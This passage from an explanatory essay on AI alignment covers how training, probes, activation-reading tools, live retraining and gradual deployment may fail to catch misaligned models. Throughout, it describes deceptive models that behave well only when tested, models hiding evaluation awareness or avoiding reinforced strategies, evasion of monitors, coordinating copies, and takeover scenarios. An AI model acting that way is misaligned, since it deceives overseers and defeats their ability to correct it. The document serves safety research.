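The method covers activations near those that sampled inputs produce, which can give the payment assistant contradictory training. Suppose one activation records approval and another records delivery, each as 1 or 0. No training invoice produces the state (1, 0), but a genuine invoice produces (1, 1), so an adversary with *r* = 1 can reach (1, 0) by changing the delivery activation to 0. The loss still compares the assistant's decision with the right answer for the original invoice, which was to pay. Training would therefore reward the assistant for paying when its internal record shows no delivery. The adversary could also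 reach (1, 0) from a rejected invoice at (0, 0) by changing the approval activation to 1, and training would then reward the assistant for refusing to pay.

These two lessons contradict each other, and neither is based on a judgement about what the assistant should do at (1, 0). The method works better for behaviour that is wrong in every situation, such as sending the company's passwords to a stranger, because the right answer stays the same however the adversary changes the activations.

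### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has found

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating how likely a catastrophic output is without finding an input that causes one. Let *M* be a model, *D* a distribution of inputs, and *C* a detector that outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

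P_{x∼D}(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1)

when this probability is so small that billions of samples might not include a single failure.

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if an action scores too high in 20 respects at once. Researchers might find a feature inside the model that causes each high score, and find that each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the features are not independent, and a single unusual situation activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

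A more systematic method approximates the whole distribution of activations at each layer of the network. Researchers start with a mathematical description of *D* and calculate the approximate distribution of the activations after the first layer. They use that to approximate the distribution after the second layer, and so on up to the detector's output. In the simplest version, they approximate every distribution as a Gaussian (a bell curve, or its equivalent in many dimensions) and track only the means, variances and covariances.

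Approximating a network's output as Gaussian can give badly wrong probabilities for rare events. For example, the network *f*(*x*) = *x* − ReLU(*x* − 1) never outputs a value above 1. If *x* is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the output has a mean of about 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation has about a 25% probability of exceeding 1, while the true probability is zero. The approximation has the right mean and variance but the wrong shape, and the probability of an extreme output depends on the shape.

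The Alignment Research Center describes a deeper problem with estimating probabilities layer by layer. Let *h* be a complicated function that gives 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer calculates *h*(*x*) and passes it on together with *x*. The second layer calculates *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the model always outputs 1. But the estimator cannot represent how *h*(*x*) depends on *x*, so it treats the two results as independent coin tosses and gives this output a probability of 0.5. To avoid this error, it would have to detect that both layers perform the same calculation, which requires modeling all the layers together.

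Rough estimates might still be enough to expose a deceptive model. Such a model tries to behave well whenever it might be under test, but it will occasionally mistake a test for real use, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. A benign model is far less likely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are usually complicated. The estimator would therefore only have to detect a large difference in risk between the two models. When the Center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed approaches based on importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

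Choosing the features is also a problem, because standard tools for finding them learn from sampled inputs, which probably include no catastrophic ones. The Center suggested fitting the features by calculation over the whole of *D* instead, which could in principle account for events too rare to sample. But a fit that rewards average accuracy still favours features that explain typical behaviour. It might leave out a feature for lethality, which might greatly help predict the risk of catastrophe but explain almost nothing about ordinary behaviour.

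Even a perfect estimator would not reveal the payment assistant's failure if *D* consisted of invoices checked by clerks. The chance of paying for missing goods on that distribution is zero, so the estimator would correctly return zero. The Center acknowledges that the estimate depends on *D* and suggests two ways to widen the distribution. One is to add random noise to the training distribution. The other is to treat a red team's method of producing inputs as a distribution and estimate the small chance that the method would eventually find a failure.

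Suppose half of the invoices are genuine, and the developers define *D* by reversing each delivery record with probability one in a million. An assistant that pays approved invoices would then pay without a recorded delivery with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, while one that pays what is owed would never do so. A sample of 50,000 invoices would have only about a 2.5% chance of including a case that distinguishes the two assistants, but calculating the probabilities exactly would distinguish them.

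If developers had thought of changing delivery records, they could have tested a changed record directly. The calculation is more useful when they don't know what to change. If an invoice had 1,000 yes-or-no features, there would be about 166 million ways to change three of them. One noisy distribution includes all of these changes, although most of the resulting invoices would not resemble those the company will receive.

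Noise helps little against a deceptive model that misbehaves only on one particular input the developers cannot produce. The Center mainly hopes to understand the input distribution as well as the model does, so that the estimate accounts for any opportunity the model can predict.

The Center explains why this might be possible by imagining a model that acts catastrophically on any input that satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula has *k* clauses, and a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If the formula is random, (7/8)^*k* is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an input satisfies all of them. This estimate could be far too low if training selected a formula that is unusually easy to satisfy, but training must then have used some information to select it. An estimator that followed training from the start might be able to obtain the same information with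 a similar amount of computation.

This hope concerns deception, where a model waiting for a chance to misbehave must have some information about that chance. The payment assistant was not waiting for one and had no information that the company would replace the clerks, so an estimator with all of the assistant's information could still have missed the change.

### Asking a model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things that the people asking cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that an important class of training methods cannot guarantee success.

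One of their examples is an AI system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and every label is right because the training data includes only code that the engineer can judge. The system might learn to report what it believes about the code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say, in which case they call it an *evaluation simulator*. Both would earn full reward in training, but the two would give different answers if they later saw code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

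The general result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on at least one other. Because the evaluator's best guess is always true on the training distributions, an honest agent with the capability and information to know the truth gives exactly the same answers there as an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it acts optimally on every one of them. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce either the honest agent or the simulator.

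The outlook is worse if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. The simulator then gets more reward than the honest agent because it reproduces the mistakes. Under some further technical conditions, every robustly capable agent is a simulator.

The theorem about a perfect evaluator is close to a formal version of premise 1. Its most questionable assumption is indifference, because real training methods have inductive biases that might favour honesty. The theorem shows that honesty is not certain but gives no probability of failure, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system describe the world using the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since an advanced system might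 have concepts that match nothing in human language.

The theorem also applies only to feedback that depends solely on the agent's behaviour, so feedback based on the agent's internals might avoid the problem. Two agents that give identical answers may calculate them differently, and such feedback could then reward one and not the other. Friedl and colleagues leave these methods to future work.

### Probes and the data behind them

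A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples. If the model represents lies differently from honest answers, the probe may detect a lie that would fool a human reader.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to choose which answers to check carefully during training. Each example in the main dataset pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. The probe reads the network's middle-layer activations at the end of an answer and flags the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. A trusted labeller then judges the flagged answers, and a cheaper one judges the rest. The researchers simulated both labellers, setting them to prefer a lie over the truth 73% of the time if the probe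 had missed the lie and 12% of the time if the probe had flagged it. They then trained the model on these preferences.

The threshold was set so that the probe caught 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 14% from one with 405 billion. Larger models seem to separate honest and deceptive answers more clearly in their activations, so this kind of oversight may improve as models grow.

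The probe had caught 99% of the original lies, but that success rate did not carry over to the trained model. If it had, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of the answers, but they made up 14%. Refitting the probe to the trained model's activations left this figure about the same, so an outdated probe does not explain the gap. Unless the AI grader mistook many honest answers for lies, the training itself probably caused a distribution shift by moving the model towards the kinds of lie that the probe missed.

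Christiano warned that if developers repeatedly train away the failures their tools reveal, they may remove the comprehensible failures and keep the incomprehensible ones. He advises anyone unsure of their tools to treat a potential catastrophe the tools reveal as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce the risk by using their probe only to route answers to labellers, not as a direct penalty. They also limit how far training can change the model.

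The researchers' clearest finding about distribution shift comes from fitting the probe to one dataset and using it on another. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a probe fitted to the main dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Probes fitted to two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of the Llama model's honest answers and 43% to 67% of the Qwen model's. Mismatched writing styles also caused false positives. A probe fitted to text from other sources flagged more than half of a smaller Llama model's own honest answers when the threshold was set to catch a large share of lies.

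Hollinsworth and colleagues present this mainly as a cost problem, since every false alarm goes to an expensive labeller, but it could also affect safety. They knew which answers in the fine-tuning data were lies, so they could measure the share caught on that data and hold it constant. Any loss of accuracy therefore had to appear as false alarms. A developer without labels for the new data would have to keep the old threshold, and the same loss of accuracy might then appear as missed lies.

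They advise developers to fit the probe to data that match the data on which it will be used. This advice is sensible during training, when developers have both kinds of data, but it gives no method for matching data from a deployment that has not happened. The lies in the main dataset are also always recognisable from the conversation, so a monitor that read only the text would do better than the probe. The experiment therefore tests how probes respond to a change of data, but not whether they can detect lies that are not recognisable from the text.

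For the payment assistant, even perfectly matched data would cause a problem. Suppose its developers want a probe that detects whether the assistant represents an invoice as owed. As before, *a* and *d* record approval and delivery as 1 or 0. Suppose the assistant represents approval three times as strongly, so that the relevant activations are 3*a* and *d*. A linear probe calculates the score

*w*₁ · 3*a* + *w*₂ · *d*

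The developers want a score of 1 for invoices that are owed and 0 for the rest. On every training invoice *a* = *d*, so any weights with 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Standard methods favor small weights and would give *w*₁ = 0.3 and *w*₂ = 0.1. An approved invoice for goods that never came then scores 0.9, and the probe wrongly classifies it as owed. The probe has learned the proxy from the same data as the assistant, so its output would add no evidence of safety to the test results.

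Developers could avoid this by fitting the probe to different material, such as delivery records that mention no invoices or approvals. They can choose these examples much more freely than realistic test cases, because the examples only have to evoke the right concept. But the probe would then have to transfer from delivery records to invoices, and the transfer experiments show that this can fail badly. A few artificial invoices with *a* and *d* set independently would solve both problems, but someone would have to think of making them.

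### Turning activations into text

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect, but newer tools describe whatever the activations seem to contain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward. Training requires no labelled examples, so researchers don't need to know beforehand which concepts matter.

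Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This matters because good behaviour in tests may depend on the model recognising them. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. They also showed that AI auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they could use the method.

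The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which phrases don't have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they could confirm this only for activations whose content they could check another way. The reward is also averaged over sampled text, so the tool may have had little training on the internal states that a new kind of situation would produce.

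The Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers, also depends on samples. Researchers build it by calculating how small changes in the activations affect later layers and averaging the results over many positions in sampled text. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. On the available tests, this version is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. However, if a discarded group resembled the states that matter in deployment, those tests might not show the loss.

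Shone and Dunlap used single neurons as detectors to avoid relying on fitted tools. The neurons generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their method doesn't need labels, but the researchers still chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activated them most strongly. If every approved invoice in the sample was also owed, those passages cannot show whether a neuron detects that an invoice was approved or that it was owed.

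Leading laboratories have meanwhile become more modest about explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems whose solutions it could measure. Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been more tractable. Anthropic now builds monitors for its deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

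The difficulty of fully explaining a model's mechanisms limits what mechanism-level evidence can currently establish. The claim "The decision to pay never depends on the approval alone" covers every route by which an approval could affect the decision, so researchers would need a nearly complete account of those mechanisms to establish it. A text description of some activations can show that a worrying thought is present, but a description that doesn't mention the thought is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't have it.

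Demand for tools that examine a model's internals is growing anyway, because monitoring its written reasoning is becoming less reliable. That kind of monitoring works only if the model writes down what matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are still poorly understood.

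Unlike pre-release tests, tools that read activations can keep working after release. When the first approved invoice arrives for goods that were never delivered, a monitor can examine the assistant's activations on that invoice. A lie detector would probably not flag it, because the assistant is not lying. A tool that describes activations in text might output something like "approved, so pay", as it would have for every genuine invoice before release. An auditor who read that description during testing and wondered why it never mentioned deliveries could have found the proxy goal without seeing an input where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions.

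## Continuing to train after deployment

According to premise 4, deployment brings distinguishing inputs that were not in the sample and that the adversary did not find. A developer could respond by continuing to train the model on the inputs it receives in deployment. If the payment assistant pays a false invoice on Monday, the developer can train it on that invoice on Tuesday, without having foreseen the problem. But this correction comes only after a failure, so it is enough only if a few failures do little harm.

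### When no single decision matters much

Christiano's 2021 essay *Low stakes alignment* works out this case. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Suppose an AI system makes *T* decisions. Let *U*_t(*y*) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs *y* at step *t* and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. The stake, ρ, is the most that any single choice of output can change this value. The delay, *k*, is the number of steps before data from one decision can influence the model that makes a later one. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

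ρ · *k* · √*T*

If an aligned system would output *y*\*_t, then decision *t* loses *U*_t(*y*\*_t) − *U*_t(*y*_t). Each difference assumes good behaviour at every later step, so the differences add up to the total loss, called total regret, without counting anything twice. When the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the standard method of making a small correction after each example keeps total regret to the order of √*T*. This holds for any sequence of inputs, so next month's invoices do not have to resemble last month's.

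Suppose the stake is 1, the delay is 10 and there are a million decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound is 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 1% of the million at stake. With a hundred million decisions, the bound would be 100,000, or 0.1% of the total.

Suppose one of the million decisions is worth a million and the rest are still worth 1 each. Because ρ is the largest stake of any decision, it rises to a million, and the bound rises to 10 billion. Only about 2 million is at stake altogether, so the bound allows the system to lose everything. Cutting the delay to 1 would lower the bound to a billion, which is still far more than the total at stake. The high-stakes decision may come only once, before the model has trained on anything like it.

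The √*T* result also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it does not apply to them directly. Christiano nevertheless expects a similar bound if training can easily find the aligned model. The experiments he knew of were consistent with this, but he was prepared to change his mind if others contradicted it.

The other assumption is that the training signal is correct. Nobody can calculate *U*_t exactly, because some effects of a decision appear only years later. Christiano therefore settles for doing as well as an aligned system in expectation. For the payment assistant, someone has to find out which invoices the company owed. The new system's approvals cannot serve as the signal, because they would reward false payments. With live training, the model no longer has to generalise far beyond its data, but whoever supplies the signal still has to judge the new cases correctly.

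A situation is low-stakes only if AI systems cannot corrupt the training process or seize resources faster than people can retrain them. This depends on the systems' surroundings as well as their decisions. Developers can partly ensure this, for example by capping payments, whereas they cannot simply give a model the right goal. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes situation, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

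### Retraining that repairs only the latest failure

To show how live training could disappoint, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that contain several ways of behaving. On a prompt *x*, such a model gives the answer *y* with probability

π_w(*y* | *x*) = Σ_i *w*_i π_i(*y* | *x*)

Each π_i is a complete policy, which may behave well on some kinds of prompt and badly on others, and *w*_i is the chance that the model uses it. In their mathematical version, training leaves the policies alone and changes only the weights. Each policy has a score η_i, and a higher score gives it a larger weight. If *r*_i is the policy's average reward on the training prompts and *R* is the average over the whole mixture, then training changes the score at the rate

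*w*_i (*r*_i − *R*)

Suppose two policies have equal weight and earn rewards of 0.6 and 0 in training. The average reward is 0.3, so the better policy's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and the other's falls at the same rate. These rates don't depend on how either policy behaves on prompts outside the training set.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that training shrinks the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight keeps gaining weight relative to the other. So if the intended goal and a proxy tie in this way, training favors whichever started with more weight. This second result depends on how training updates the scores. Under the natural gradient, another standard method, the ratio of the tied policies' weights stays the same.

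The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, with easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were otherwise identical. One policy, "Alice", answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 examples until it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names.

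The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on label B. The questions were the same for both labels, so the model had not forgotten the science. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. A developer who measured accuracy only on the label used in training would have seen steady improvement and missed the collapse on the other label.

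The researchers varied the set-up in several ways:

| Version | Accuracy where trained | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Larger model (Gemma 3 27B) | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Science and reading questions, without labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Policies that reason in English or Chinese, without names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

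Training on more kinds of input did not prevent the problem. Another experiment used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under those three labels. Accuracy rose to about 60% under them and fell to zero under B, C and E.

The experiment most relevant to live training used years as labels. Each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first the model mostly used the 2024 policy. After training on 2025 questions, it used the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026 questions, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round of training corrected the model's behavior on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

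The setup largely guaranteed the zero for 2027, because none of the policies answered 2027 questions. The first round of training is more informative. The 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward on 2025 questions, so training could have fixed performance on both years' questions by selecting the 2026 policy. Instead, it mostly selected the 2025 policy, which had supplied three times as many fine-tuning examples. This fits the theorem about tied policies.

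The damage from this pattern depends on how precisely a model can distinguish new inputs from old ones. If it can distinguish them only by year, and retraining takes ten decisions, it would fail about ten times each January. But if it could detect whether any input was newer than its latest training data, it could fail on every decision, because live inputs are always newer. In the earlier example, it would then lose the whole million instead of 10,000. The convex theory rules this out, but nobody has proved the same for neural networks. However, developers would soon notice a model that always failed, so a model that failed only on rare new inputs is the more serious concern.

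These models are highly artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately taught them the conditional behaviour, mostly using explicit labels and policies that stated their own names. They could remove each of these features separately but struggled to remove them all at once. They offer the models as proof that such failures can occur, but do not claim that ordinary training produces the same mechanism. Evidence that safety training sometimes carries over to new settings is a reason to expect ordinary models to do better. The researchers suggest removing clues about time from prompts if failures tied to dates turn out to be likely.

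### A safety case that relies on live training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes what a developer would have to establish to rely on this approach. It considers a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate between two AI systems, judged by a human or a model that imitates one.

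The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Live training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Claim 3 is the response to distribution shift. The company uses debate to judge every action the agent takes after deployment, and regularly retrains the agent with the same kind of reward as before.

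Claim 4 depends on strict limits. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and produces a research paper. The company then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if a separately trained checker accepts it in every one of several debates. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent chose each remaining error to do as much damage as possible, and argue that effective sabotage would still need more bad actions than the agent could take.

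They give a version of the regret bound that allows for an imperfect training signal:

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With a stake of 1, a delay of 10 and an error rate ε′ of 1%, both terms equal 10,000 after a million decisions. After a hundred million, the first is 100,000 and the second is 1,000,000. Retraining can update a model that lags behind its signal, but it cannot fix errors in the signal.

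An average error rate may also be a poor guide to the number of errors in a single run. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 50 errors. If errors were independent, the chance of 50 in one run would be less than one in a trillion. But if the agent saved its errors for certain runs, it could make 50 in every fifth run and none in the others, with the same average. The developer therefore has to show that errors do not cluster. Frequent retraining within a run would help with errors that debate can detect, but the agent might choose errors that debate cannot detect. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

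The largest gap in the case concerns claim 1. A model might avoid some highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. Buhl and colleagues do not think present techniques could support a strong version of the argument. They also say that claims 3 and 4 fail when a few errors could be disastrous. In such cases, developers could judge proposed actions and train on them before the agent carries any out. They could also develop ways to find situations in which a model would behave badly, and use those situations to make training data that closely resemble deployment.

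*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much work on alignment safety cases for focusing on why a released system will do nothing bad. It argues that safety should also come from careful decisions throughout development. Live training cannot replace those decisions, because claims 1 and 2 concern what happens before release.

### The shift that may remain

Developers can add many kinds of deployment input to training, such as new types of invoice, later dates and unfamiliar software. But Evan Hubinger, who led the 2024 study of models that misbehave on a trigger, thinks some differences between training and deployment are very hard to remove. One example he gives is the shift from a situation in which a model could not profitably turn against its developers to one in which it could. A test that gives the model no real chance of success omits the condition that may lead it to turn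 against them. This shift could also happen before release, because a model might become able to do serious harm during training.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer who gets through the first dangerous situation safely still has to get through later ones, perhaps with more capable systems. But the first success is evidence that the method works, and the system that passed may be able to help with the next situation.

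Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more pessimistic argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He compares advanced AI with space probes, which engineers test carefully on Earth but cannot repair by hand after launch. In 1982, NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Live training has the same weakness if a model's failure can disable the retraining meant to fix it.

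Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but denies that they will learn enough, because any experiment humanity can survive takes place under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Some replies to the essay point out that this leaves open the most important question, which is how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. The space-probe examples show that careful testing can miss a fatal fault, but not how likely that is for AI. Christiano has argued that developers can learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and trial and error.

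It is also unclear whether developers must ever let an AI system have the power to do irreversible harm. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes several ways AI systems could become able to take power from humanity. A single system might be able to do it alone. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system, and that they should try. It may be harder to prevent a group of systems from being able to do it together, because people may need some powerful AI systems to guard against others.

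Systems might also cause a disaster without coordinating, if many sought power at about the same time. A war, for example, could give them all an opportunity at once. If their attempts were more spread out, people would have more time to notice and correct each one. Retraining helps in that case, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting, because correction is fast compared with the growth of the damage.

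### Raising the stakes gradually

Developers who deploy gradually try to make use of this. They start with limited access, close supervision and tasks where mistakes are reversible, then relax the limits as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents progress towards very capable AI as a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, no step has to be a large jump.

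Recent experience supports part of the argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. This is an instance of premise 4, and OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic failures, because OpenAI could still pause and change the model.

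Whether a gradual approach exposes a problem depends on when the model starts to misbehave. Suppose the company lets the payment assistant pay only small invoices at first and raises the limit in stages. The assistant pays false invoices of any size if they are approved, so checking deliveries would probably expose the proxy goal while the sums were small. But a model that intended to steal only when nobody could recover the money would behave well at every earlier stage, so its good record at low limits would be little evidence of what it would do at the highest.

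A model like this might still reveal itself early if it expects further training to change its goal. It may then take a poor chance now instead of waiting for a better one. Hubinger agrees that live training could make it harder for a deceptive model to turn against its developers. But he does not think delaying this is clearly good, because an early attempt that people can reverse would at least warn them.

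Developers could also limit how much each update changes the model, using a measure such as *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to their possible outputs. This would restrict broad changes in behaviour, but a dangerous change can be very narrow. Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful action from 0.1% to 99.9% on one input in a million and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is about 6.9 on that input but about 0.000007 on average over all inputs, so a limit on the average would hardly restrict such a change.

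An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes "Bumpers", a plan that relies on catching misalignment in time even without a deep understanding of the model. Its main hypothesis is that if an early, very capable system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm occurs, though perhaps only after deployment. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should be responsible for proving them. For gradual deployment, the assumption that most needs evidence is that a dangerous model will show detectable signs while people can still retrain it or shut it down.
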